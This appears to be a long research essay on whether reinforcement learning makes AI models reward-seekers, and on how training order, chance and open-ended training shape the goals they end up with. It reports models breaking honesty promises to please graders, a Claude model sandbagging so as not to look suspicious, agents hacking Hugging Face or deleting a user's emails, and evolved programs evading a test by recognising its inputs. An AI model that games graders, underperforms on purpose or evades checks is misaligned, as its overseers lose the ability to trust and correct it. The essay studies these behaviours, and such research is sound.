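Training on documents instills a belief about what the grader prefers without drawing attention to it during the task. Writing the preference into the task would be simpler, but some of the invented preferences are absurd. In one, OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. A model that read this in a prompt would probably not believe it, or would suspect a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

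Højmark and colleagues applied the method to snapshots from a training run of o3 that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. On 14 programming tests, they looked at three harmless style choices, such as whether the code used double quotation marks. Later snapshots increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, although the size of the trend varied between tests. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities. This suggests that training had changed how the models treated graders in particular.

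The most striking result comes from a task in which the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can complete the work only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues ran about 300 attempts for each combination of snapshot and documents. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
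|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot kept its promise in 91% of attempts when it believed the grader valued honesty. Tested only under that condition, it would have looked more honest than the early snapshot.

Before it was given any documents, the late snapshot already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Documents describing the grader as rewarding finishing the task therefore changed that rate little, while those describing it as rewarding honesty changed it a lot. Both sets of documents lowered the early snapshot's rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both snapshots somewhat more honest. This would distort the separate percentages more than the difference between the two columns.

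They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. In the ordinary version, the documents shifted behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. Learning to cheat thus seems to make a model more responsive to graders, even when it has no test to cheat on.

The o3 experiment compares less training with more training, not narrow training with varied training. Later snapshots differ from early ones in many ways, including how capable they are, and they may also be better at recognising when they are being graded. Højmark and colleagues argue that better recognition could produce reward-seeking even without extra reinforcement learning. Their results fit the toy model, but they would fit equally well if variety made no difference and longer training caused the whole effect.

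The method may also underestimate reward-seeking in the most capable models, because some of them recognised the conflict between authorities as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so it was seeking reward even though its choice would suggest otherwise.

Researchers can also read what models write as they reason. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots discussed the grader in 30–32% of attempts and acted in ways aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Anthropic has published similar observations. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude model obtained the correct answers without authorization, then deliberately handed in an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". However, a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. Comparing two copies of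 a model with opposite beliefs also detects that influence.

### A different result in Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The effect did not appear. vigji published the documents, the code and every test output, so others can check whether the method worked as intended.

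This is one small project from a training course, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models more reward-seeking. Differences between the models could explain the conflicting results. Olmo 3 had instruction and preference training before its reinforcement learning, while the o3 run had no safety training. The o3 run may also have been much longer or more varied. In the toy model, a habit that is rare enough at the start never becomes common, so one model could show no effect and another a strong one. Neither result tests the toy model, then, unless someone measures the starting rate.

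Reinforcement learning did change a related behaviour in the Olmo family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions, one of which had about three more weeks of RLVR but otherwise the same training. The version with more training was roughly twice as likely to say it thought it was being tested. Across the whole pipeline, such remarks were very rare in early training, became more common when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply during preference training, and rose again with reinforcement learning. This is compatible with vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without pursuing what the test rewards, though reward-seeking would require the ability to notice tests.

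Meinke, a co-author of both the o3 study and the Apollo Research framework, is much more confident and writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Meinke cites an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into companies had surely never earned reward in training, so Meinke infers that the models generalized to it from pursuing reward. That reading is plausible, but the Olmo result is a reason not to extend it to every model trained with reinforcement learning.

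### Why more levels may not remove it

The usual way to correct a wrong goal is to add distinguishing levels, where pursuing that goal earns less reward. When the wrong goal is reward itself, there may be no such levels. If the grader is right on 99% of tasks but rejects an honest solution and accepts a fake one on the other 1%, a reward-seeking model can score higher than an equally skilled honest model by submitting fakes on that 1%.

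| | Aims at what the developers want | Aims at what the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward where the grader is right | 1 | 1 |
| Reward where the grader is wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.99 | 1 |

Adding a million more tasks of the first kind changes nothing, because both models get full marks on them. Adding tasks of the second kind makes things worse, because training penalizes the model with the right goal. An algorithm that searches for high regret, measured by the same grader, would find no regret in the reward-seeker. The minimax regret theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees good performance only as measured by the reward used in training.

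Højmark and colleagues draw the same conclusion for language models, as long as the reward-seeker correctly predicts what the grader will reward. When it guesses wrong, it loses reward. Designers could exploit this by leaving a fake grading script where the model will find it, while the real grader rewards what the user asked for. A model that follows the fake script would then score badly, but training could correct that mistake by teaching the model either to follow the user or to spot fake scripts.

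Training on examples of good behaviour has this problem too. If a reward-seeker lies in one situation and training penalizes the lie, the model may conclude only that graders dislike lies in similar situations. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier research in which training against misbehaviour generalized significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders.

Some proposed remedies are meant to change which motive training reinforces when a model scores highly. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt permits cheating, so a model that cheats is following instructions. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) raises the concern that this may still reinforce reward-seeking and only tie it to the kind of environment in which the prompt appeared. Nobody can yet predict whether the training will reinforce instruction-following or reward-seeking.

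Another idea is to remove what the model knows about graders. Puria would probably support removing knowledge of specific training environments and tests, but is more cautious about removing general knowledge of how training works. Models currently seem to follow automated graders to the letter but try harder to understand what people mean. If a model could no longer tell graders from people, training might reinforce literal compliance as a general habit, and the model could start taking people's requests as literally as it takes test scripts. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but it would spread the behaviour the intervention was supposed to prevent.

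### A model need not think about reward

A reinforcement learning agent can learn to take rewarded actions without any concept of reward. The mouse in the cheese maze, for example, has no concept of a grader. *Physics of RL* gives the extreme case of an agent that memorises the best action for every situation in training. It would score perfectly without ever thinking about its score, however long training lasted.

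This is a good reply to the claim that reinforcement learning must produce reward-seekers, but a weaker one to the claim about variety, because memorising gets harder as the number of environments grows. A language model also already knows a lot about tests, scores and graders from its training text, so it doesn't have to learn the concept of reward from scratch.

A related reply is that cheating by current models is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than people think. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that o3 would have seized control of its own reward signal if it could. The commenter thinks o3 wanted to "solve the task" in certain kinds of programming, and that this drive probably didn't extend much further. The commenter still expects that reinforcement learning could turn sufficiently capable models into at least partial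 fitness-seekers. An intense drive to finish the task could also cause some of the same harm as reward-seeking, since a model with that drive would also break a promise that got in its way.

In the contrastive test, a model whose only goal is to finish the task should break its promise equally often whatever it believes about the grader. The late o3 snapshot's rate of promise-breaking varied with those beliefs, so a drive to finish the task can't fully explain its behaviour.

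### Other habits that pay everywhere

The toy model's equations are not specific to reward. Careful arithmetic also helps on many tasks, as one reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, and so does checking one's work. The motive "do what the user is asking for" likewise applies to every task that has a user, and it earns full reward wherever the grader agrees with the user. If varied training favours whatever transfers between tasks, it should favour this motive as well.

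Which of two general motives wins then depends heavily on how common each is at the start. Suppose a model acts on what the user wants in 30% of attempts, reasons about reward in 1%, and uses local tricks in the other 69%. The first two each earn 0.6 on average and the local tricks earn 0.4, so the overall average is 0.462. In a standard version of these equations for several options, the push on each option is its share of attempts multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The push is therefore 0.041 for serving the user and 0.0014 for seeking reward, a thirtyfold difference that comes entirely from their starting shares.

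*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that training can only reward or penalise motives the model tries. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers therefore have some influence over the outcome by making good motives common and bad ones rare.

Grader errors work against this head start. Suppose serving the user accounts for 99% of attempts and reward-seeking for 1%, but grader errors give reward-seeking an extra 0.01 of reward. The push towards reward-seeking is then only about 0.0001, so reward-seeking grows slowly, but nothing in the equations reverses that growth while the errors remain. The grader's accuracy could matter as much as the variety of tasks, and the two may conflict, because reliable graders are easier to write for a few well-understood tasks than for thousands of new ones.

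### Varied training on good behaviour

In 2026, OpenAI reported encouraging results from training models to behave well in varied situations. Its researchers wrote realistic scenarios in fields such as health, science and education, and used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. They then tested the models on more than 50 benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behaviour. The models did better on over 80% of these than models trained with the same amount of computation but without the scenarios. The gains extended beyond the fields used in training and persisted under attempts to push the models into behaving badly.

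In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models, because OpenAI had not published its scenarios. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, or about 51,000 in all. The model improved on fields left out of training and on general alignment benchmarks. It also better resisted prompts telling it to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their scenarios weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

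These experiments are good evidence that rewarding the right things across varied situations can spread good behaviour, as the toy model would predict for a beneficial habit that transfers well. They don't isolate the effect of variety, though, because the scenarios differ from ordinary training in what they reward as well as in how diverse they are. A useful control would reward the same traits in a single field for the same number of attempts.

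The benchmark scores also don't show why the models behave better. Graders reward good behaviour in training, so a model that aims to be truthful and a model that gives truthful answers because graders reward them would both get full marks. The second model could also do well on dozens of alignment benchmarks if it recognised them as tests. Resisting harmful prompts is somewhat better evidence that a model has the first motive, but a model with the second would also resist if it expected graders to reward resistance.

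The contrastive method could help tell these motives apart. Researchers could teach two copies of the improved model opposite beliefs about whether its grader values truthfulness, then see whether both still tell the truth. Much of what researchers would need is already public, since Samyani and Jozdien have released their trained models and vigji has released code for the belief test.

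## How training order and chance shape the final goal

If two motives earn full reward on every task, the reward doesn't favor either one. Which motive the agent ends up with may then depend on what it learned earlier or which actions it happened to try first. Both factors can matter more in coevolving training, because the tasks depend on the agent, and two runs that start from the same rules can soon have different levels and opponents. The best data on the effect of order come from much simpler training, in which researchers fixed the sequence beforehand.

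### One goal after another

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Each maze was a new 8-by-8 grid in which about a fifth of the squares were walls. An agent got 1 point for touching the object, which ended the attempt, and lost 0.1 for every other move. Each stage of training lasted 3 million moves. Twelve agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, trained for only a single stage. The other 96 of the 108 agents were copies of these twelve, trained for a second stage on a red or black object.

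A single score for each object predicted about 90% of the held-out choices between two objects. Averaging these scores across all red objects, or all crosses, shows how much that feature attracts an agent.

Some features attracted agents much more than others. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of any shape, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross mattered most, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, mattered least. Earlier research had found a similar preference for shape in this type of network, so a different type might learn other goals from the same mazes.

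Early goals also persisted. One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses. After the second stage it went for crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. One likely reason is that the second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so an agent that still sought them lost no reward.

An old goal can also keep an agent from fully learning a new one. When an agent trained on red diamonds was then trained on red crosses, its preference for red grew stronger, but it came to value the cross shape far less than an agent trained only on red crosses. It already sought out red things, so it could find the red cross without learning much about its shape. In some training pipelines, the agent's reward did not dip when the goal changed. Animals show a similar effect. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later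 appears together with the tone.

Blocking makes the order of training matter. If two goals share a feature, reversing the stages can greatly change the agent's preferences, and the cross shape often influences them much less when it comes second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features. Agents trained on more distinct features also pursued more kinds of object.

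### Predicting preferences from the pipeline

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, simulates how training changes an agent's preferences. The real networks have 4.8 million adjustable numbers, but the simulation has ten, collected in a list $w$. It works as follows:

1. **Describe each object.** A list $\phi$ has ten entries, one for each of four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.
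2. **Give the object a value**, $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The table $S$ stays fixed during the simulated training. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature spills over to others.
3. **Turn values into choices.** The chance of reaching object $a$ rather than object $b$ or nothing is $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1)$.
4. **Simulate a stage of training.** In 100 small steps, the method changes $w$ to increase $J=\Pi+\tau h(\Pi)$. Here $\Pi$ is the chance of reaching the goal, $h(\Pi)$ is largest when that chance is one half, and $\tau$ sets how much this second term counts.
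5. **Continue with the next stage.** The method keeps the current $w$ and repeats step 4 with the new goal. The final $w$ gives the predicted choices for every pair of objects.

The term $h$ keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. If the mazes contain only the goal object, training raises or lowers the goal's value until it reaches $1/\tau$. Starting from $w_0$, a completed stage gives

$$w=w_0+\frac{\tau^{-1}-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\|S^{T}\phi\|^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

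The numerator is the gap between the goal's target value and its current value. If the agent already values red, the gap for a red cross is smaller, so the cross shape gains less value.

In a simplified case, no value spills over between features, every value starts at zero and the target is 1. Each feature of the goal then closes a share of the gap proportional to its learning speed. In the fitted model, these speeds are about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond.

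| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

The two agents that trained in two stages trained on the same two goals for the same length of time, but in a different order. If they had to choose between a blue cross and a blue diamond, the one that trained on red diamonds first would favour the diamond, and the other would favour the cross.

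### How accurate the predictions are

The table $S$, the setting $\tau$ and the starting value contain 57 numbers in total, which are the same for every agent. To fit and test them, Brown and Young added 190 agents whose training included mazes with a second, worthless object, bringing the total to 298 agents. They fitted the numbers on three quarters of the pipelines and predicted the rest, repeating this until every pipeline had been held out. The error in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, with zero meaning a perfect prediction.

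| What the prediction takes into account | Error on unseen pipelines |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so every outcome is equally likely | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage | 0.207 |
| All stages in order, but no spillover between features | 0.179 |
| All stages, but not their order | 0.155 |
| All stages in order, with spillover | 0.153 |

A method of this kind cannot reach zero error, because even scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices leave an error of 0.092. On the agents used for fitting, the full method identified the favoured object in about 88% of clear-cut pairs, or 79% excluding attempts that reached neither object.

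Predictions based only on the last stage were much worse, so earlier goals clearly affected the final one. Knowing the order improved predictions by only 0.002, which is less than the standard error of either figure. The choice of pipelines may be part of the reason. Reversing the order has a large effect when two goals share exactly one feature, but only 40 of the 108 agents that trained without the extra object had such goals. Brown and Young also suspect that their equations don't fully capture the effects of order.

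A harder test fitted the 57 numbers on agents with one stage of training, then used them to predict the preferences of agents with two. The error was 0.185 for the full method, 0.202 when it ignored the order of the stages and 0.264 when it used only the last stage. Since the fitting data included no second stages, this is decent evidence that the method describes something real about how the preferences form.

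Each agent trained with only one random seed, so the experiment can't separate luck from mistakes in the method. But the results do show that luck had a limited effect in these mazes, because predictions based on the pipeline alone could not have been this accurate if the seed had determined most of an agent's preferences.

### How early luck can grow

Luck could matter more when two behaviours earn the same reward. Geodesic, a research group that includes Young, published toy models of this case in 2026. The simplest has three actions, where two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. The push on each action is again its share of attempts multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The two rewarded actions exceed the average by the same amount, so the more common one gets the bigger push and the gap between them keeps widening.

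Suppose two good actions earn the same reward, and the agent starts by taking the first 20% of the time, the second 10% of the time, and a bad action otherwise. The average reward is 0.3, and the pushes on the good actions are 0.14 and 0.07. By the time the agent succeeds 99% of the time, it takes the first action about 14 times as often as the second, up from twice as often at the start.

These figures are for training that uses exact averages. Real training estimates the averages from a limited number of attempts, and in Geodesic's simulations this made runs with identical starting points end differently. If both good actions start out equally common, one will usually turn up more often in the first few samples, and its lead then grows. Smaller samples and larger training steps made the runs differ more.

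When the rewards are unequal, the starting point has a different effect. In another of Geodesic's examples, an AI model can solve 80% of its tasks properly, but a cheat works on all of them. Suppose it tries to solve tasks properly in 20% of attempts, cheats in 1% and fails in the rest. Its average reward is 0.17, so the push towards proper work is about 15 times as strong as the push towards cheating. But once the model nearly always works properly, its average reward is close to 0.8, and only cheating still earns more than the average. With enough further training, the model switches to cheating. Starting with a strong tendency towards proper work delays the switch, but prevents it only if training stops early enough. When training relies on samples, a few runs can also find the cheat early by chance and keep using it, even from a starting point that would be safe on average.

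Geodesic then applies the same equations to motives. An aligned motive and a misaligned one produce the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Three simulated runs with different starting mixtures of the two had identical success curves in training, but only the one that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations. Geodesic notes that this is a model of training on a single task and doesn't prove that language models behave this way. One experiment it cites found a similar pattern in language models, but the researchers had deliberately started those models with a mixture of motives.

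### Sixty runs with a self-chosen reward

Runs varied most strikingly in Zhong's toy project, in which a small language model set its own reward. All 60 runs used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, so prompt order can't explain why the models ended up with such different personas.

Most of the prompts were moral dilemmas or were about the model itself, such as its welfare. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers and then rated each one without being given any criteria. Training made the answers with above-average ratings more likely. The reward for the rating depended only on whether it was a valid number, so the model did not gain directly from rating itself generously. In one version of the rating question, the model was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The other version just asked for a rating.

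Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, and always denied having feelings. After training, one version claimed to be Llama-3, a model from another company, and another claimed to be the "Guardian Angel of China". Many versions claimed to have feelings or to be conscious. Zhong warns that many had started to answer yes to any question, which explains some of these claims. Still, the trained models were largely consistent from one question to the next, so their answers weren't just noise.

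A plausible explanation is that the same network writes the answers and judges them. If a few early answers make it slightly more devout, it may also start to rate devout answers more highly. In Geodesic's toy model, training amplifies chance differences, but the rewards are fixed. Here the rewards can also shift in the direction the model is already drifting. Zhong's experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also measures how the models describe themselves, which may differ from what they would pursue if they had to act.

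The natural comparison would be 60 runs with the same model and prompts, but rated by a frozen copy of the original model. No such data seem to exist. The nearest case is *What am I, if not an AI?*, a 2026 forum post that describes training two language models, with an outside reward, not to identify as AI. The reward didn't specify what they should identify as instead. Mistral 7B mostly became the same Catholic American woman, while Llama 3.1 8B produced a wider range of people, mostly rural and working-class Americans. The "runs" in the post appear to be repeated conversations with the same trained model, so although they seem to vary far less than Zhong's, they don't show whether a second training run would have produced the same woman.

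Experiments with several training seeds give better, though mixed, evidence on fixed rewards. In the games used by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned the same wrong goal every time. In the simpler mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, a new seed could change which colour an agent preferred. Chang and colleagues trained a language model five times, and one run didn't learn the boxing habit that the other four did. So a fixed reward doesn't guarantee the same goal in every run. It probably leads to more similar goals across runs than a reward that can change as the model changes, but nobody has tested this with everything else held equal.

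### Rewards that evolve with the environment

Runs don't necessarily diverge when the reward changes. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates creatures called Ents, which eat plants, reproduce and live for up to about 200 seconds. All the Ents share one policy, which keeps learning throughout the run. Each Ent has its own reward weights, including 0.3 for picking up a coin, 0.3 for food and 1 for producing offspring. Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time away from eating and breeding.

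Every Ent inherits its weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward of each kind an Ent should have earned by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its own earnings with that expectation. If it has earned more than expected from coins, its offspring inherit a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation, and if it has earned less, both go down. Survival also affects which weights spread, even though it isn't part of this rule, because Ents that starve early leave few offspring.

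Bailey then made coins increasingly plentiful. In a preliminary test with a fixed policy, populations coped with up to 30 new coins every ten seconds and always died out at 50 or more. In the main experiment, the supply rose from 10 to either 107 or 150 over the first 10,000 seconds and kept rising after that. The table shows how many populations survived.

| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
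|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The policy and the reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| The policy, the reward weights and the Ents' genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse by roughly half, but the Ents kept getting better at collecting coins. Once the weights could change, the Ents came to value coins less and left many on the ground. Letting their genes change as well, which affected traits such as body size, did not help when the supply rose quickly.

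Chance visibly affected the weights early on. Some families happened to collect many coins and passed on higher weights for them, while others collected few and passed on lower weights. But families with a high weight for coins had fewer offspring. With the genes fixed, the weight for coins ended between 0.03 and 0.06 in every surviving population, down from 0.3 at the start. The weight for food varied more, from 0.22 to 0.42.

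In other versions of the experiment, the coins had a real effect. When the coins supplied energy and helped the Ents reproduce, the weight for coins rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 populations, and the weight for food fell to well under half its starting value. When the coins were mildly poisonous, the coin weight fell almost to zero and nine of 12 populations survived. When the poison was stronger, all 12 populations died out. Ents that had never seen coins learned to collect the beneficial ones and ignored the useless ones.

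The environment therefore made the final rewards fairly repeatable, at least among the survivors. Zhong's language model had no comparable outside test, so a persona that rated itself highly could persist however strange it was. Bailey also limited how far the rewards could drift by choosing the seven things an Ent could be rewarded for and keeping the penalty for pain fixed.

But a repeatable result may not be the one the designer intended. Bailey originally rewarded coin collecting, and the population survived by giving it up. The experiment was meant to test this, but a designer who actually wanted coins would have lost the goal they specified.

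### When tasks alternate

Long coevolving runs seldom consist of two separate stages. A level-choosing algorithm may bring back an old maze after a thousand new ones, and self-play can cycle through the same opponents. Brown and Young trained agents for at most two stages, but their equations give a prediction for goals that keep returning.

Suppose training in the simplified calculation above alternates between red crosses and red diamonds. After about three rounds, starting with either one leads to nearly the same values, 0.64 for red and 0.36 each for the cross and the diamond. Each stage moves the value of its own goal back to 1, and training can reach only one set of values that satisfies both goals. The same holds for more goals if training can reach a set of values that satisfies them all and each goal keeps coming back. In this model, order has a lasting effect only when training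 never revisits the earlier tasks.

This reassuring result depends on training to lower a value that has overshot its target, which the term $h$ does in the model. But a real agent that likes red crosses slightly too much still gets full reward, so it may never unlearn the excess.

The result also assumes that the agent has one set of preferences for all situations. The conjecture about changing training objectives allows for several, depending on how the phases of training relate to each other:

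| | The agent can tell the phases apart | The agent can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **The same habits pay in every phase** | One general disposition | One general disposition |
| **The phases reward conflicting habits** | A separate specialist for each phase | Each phase partly overwrites the last |

Suppose a mouse must go to the cheese in blue mazes and to the corner in green ones. It can learn both rules and switch by colour. If all the mazes look alike, it can only follow the more recent rule, so its goal depends on when training stops. Alternating between the rules more often during training should make overwriting less complete, because each phase is too short to erase what the mouse learned in the others. In Brown and Young's second stage, the old goal was usually absent, so their agents could keep both goals without conflict. Their results may therefore not carry over to training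 in which a new task penalises what an old one rewarded.

The forum post *RL creates split personas* applies a similar idea to language models, proposing that training in different environments produces different personas. The finding that later snapshots of o3 increasingly sided with their grader suggests instead a single character that works out what each grader wants, and the post leaves open which description is better. The difference matters for training order because a single character would carry what it learned in one environment into all the others, so early tasks could shape everything that follows. Separate personas would each depend mainly on their own environment, and a new environment might bring out any one of them.

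The conjecture also suggests why inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt that permits cheating, might help. When a model learns to be helpful and then earns reward by cheating, the two phases of training conflict, and the model may develop a second character for programming tests. The prompt removes this conflict, so the model is less likely to develop one.

### Longer training

Brown and Young mention two opposite effects that longer training could have. Neural networks tend to become less able to learn as training continues, which would give early goals an extra advantage. But other research suggests that very long training can overcome a network's preference for easy features, in which case salience and early goals might matter less. The mouse that Elliott and colleagues studied fits the second possibility, since it ran to the corner for a long stage of training before it switched to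 the cheese. However, the cheese was outside the corner in a large share of its mazes, so the mouse kept losing reward until it changed.

In a coevolving run, the tasks also respond to chance events in training. An algorithm that selects for high regret will pick levels where the agent's current goal fails, so two mice that start with different wrong goals could both learn to seek the cheese, through different sequences of levels. If the tasks favor what the agent already does well, an early habit may get more practice and become stronger, as when two opponents settle into fighting only on the ground. When a goal earns full reward on every available task, a regret-seeking algorithm has no failures to correct, and Geodesic's model suggests that the starting point and early luck could then determine which goal the agent ends up with.

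None of these studies ran an experiment that could separate the effects of sequence and chance. Researchers could record every level and opponent from one coevolving run, train 20 new agents on that recording with different seeds, and train another 20 agents, each in its own coevolving run. If the agents trained on the recording mostly shared a goal and the others did not, the sequence would be determining the goal. If both groups varied equally, chance within the agent would be the more likely cause. The mazes with movable cheese are small enough for this experiment, and testing the agents with cheese, dishes and corners in separate places would show which goal each had learned.

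## What open-endedness implies for forecasting

Brown and Young could forecast what their agents would choose because they knew every stage of training in advance. The stages of open-ended training can't be listed in advance, since new tasks keep appearing in response to what the agent can do. Some researchers conclude that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. If they are right, it may be impossible to forecast the goals of an agent trained this way.

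### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, research papers or successive versions of an agent's policy. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number $T$. The prediction error is $\ell(t,T)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over chance.

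The artifacts are novel if, however long the observer has watched, a later one always comes along that the observer would predict less well:

$$\forall t,\;\forall T>t,\;\exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

They are learnable if watching for longer always improves the prediction of any given artifact:

$$\forall T,\;\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

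A system is open-ended to an observer if both conditions hold. Suppose someone tries to predict how future versions of a Go program will play, with these errors on an arbitrary scale:

| Versions seen so far | Error on version 40 | Error on version 50 | Error on version 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The errors grow along each row, as novelty requires, and shrink down each column, as learnability requires. In this example a forecast 30 versions ahead always has an error of 30, so the observer never gets better at forecasting that far ahead, even though it keeps learning. The definition also allows systems in which such forecasts improve.

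Hughes and colleagues show why both conditions matter with two examples of a television that isn't open-ended. In the first, the screen shows pure noise. The observer soon learns how the noise is distributed, and nothing less predictable follows. In the second, someone keeps switching to an arbitrary channel, so the surprises continue, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

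Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer and how long they watch. An observer who knew the perfect strategy for Go, and tracked only how well each version of a program did against it, would never find the program novel. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, the agent that adapts to new XLand tasks, is open-ended to a human observer for about a month of training. After that, its novelty levels off because its network and its space of tasks are limited.

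### The case for built-in unpredictability

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) had already made the case less formally. Designers in ordinary machine learning specify roughly what they want and optimize for it, whereas in an open-ended search they set up incentives and an environment and see what emerges, so their role is closer to regulating an economy than designing a product.

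Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the search may not reward what the experimenter hopes for, and the resulting agents may not pursue what the search rewards. For example, biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but people pursue stand-ins such as food and sex, and many use birth control. Small early differences can also grow as organisms or agents adapt to one another. The eventual products may be so remote from the starting conditions that predicting them seems intractable.

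It is not settled how predictable open-ended searches are. They may have higher-level regularities, called attractors, that make some outcomes predictable. The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control pests failed to do so and did great ecological damage.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a revision of a 2025 paper, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that open-ended AI is "intrinsically unpredictable". They derive this from the novelty condition, under which some later artifact will always seem less probable than the ones before it, whatever an observer knows today. That artifact might be a discovery that helps someone make a biological weapon, so a system that seems safe now may produce something unsafe later. In traditional reinforcement learning,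 they argue, a forecaster can at least expect high-reward behaviour to be more likely than low-reward behaviour. An open-ended system has no fixed objective on which to base that expectation.

One of their real examples is an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its working memory, and it began deleting the user's emails. Nobody had predicted this dangerous behaviour, but it didn't come from a change of goal, because the agent was still pursuing the task it had been given.

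### Surprises in digital evolution

Such systems have long surprised the people who built them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, Karl Sims rewarded creatures for their average ground speed, hoping for new ways to walk. The creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. In another, a system for repairing software scored programs by comparing their output with answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which it and its competitors received perfect scores.

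Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves when they encountered them. Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards.

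These stories show that surprises happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 from 90 submissions to a call for surprising anecdotes, and nobody counted the experiments that went as expected. They also define surprise as a gap between the outcome and what the experimenter expected, so a better-informed experimenter might have been less surprised.

In all three cases, the surprising part was the method. The towers moved fast, the program that deleted the files got a perfect score, and the self-copying programs spread. Each time, someone could have correctly predicted that whatever raised the score or the number of copies would become more common. Lehman and colleagues also have a category for experiments that arrived at solutions already found in nature, which suggests that some outcomes recur under very different conditions.

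### From outputs to goals

The definition of open-endedness concerns what a system produces, and a system with a single stable goal can produce endless novelty. Hughes and colleagues' first example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Successive versions found moves that experts thought improbable. Experts improved by studying these moves, but later versions could still beat them. Throughout, training rewarded the program only for winning. An observer would keep finding its moves novel but could always predict that it was trying to win.

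A system can be open-ended in its strategies but not in its goals, because under the definition the observer decides which features of the artifacts count towards the error. The hide-and-seek agents seem to have been like this, since their exploits surprised the researchers but still served the goal of hiding or seeking.

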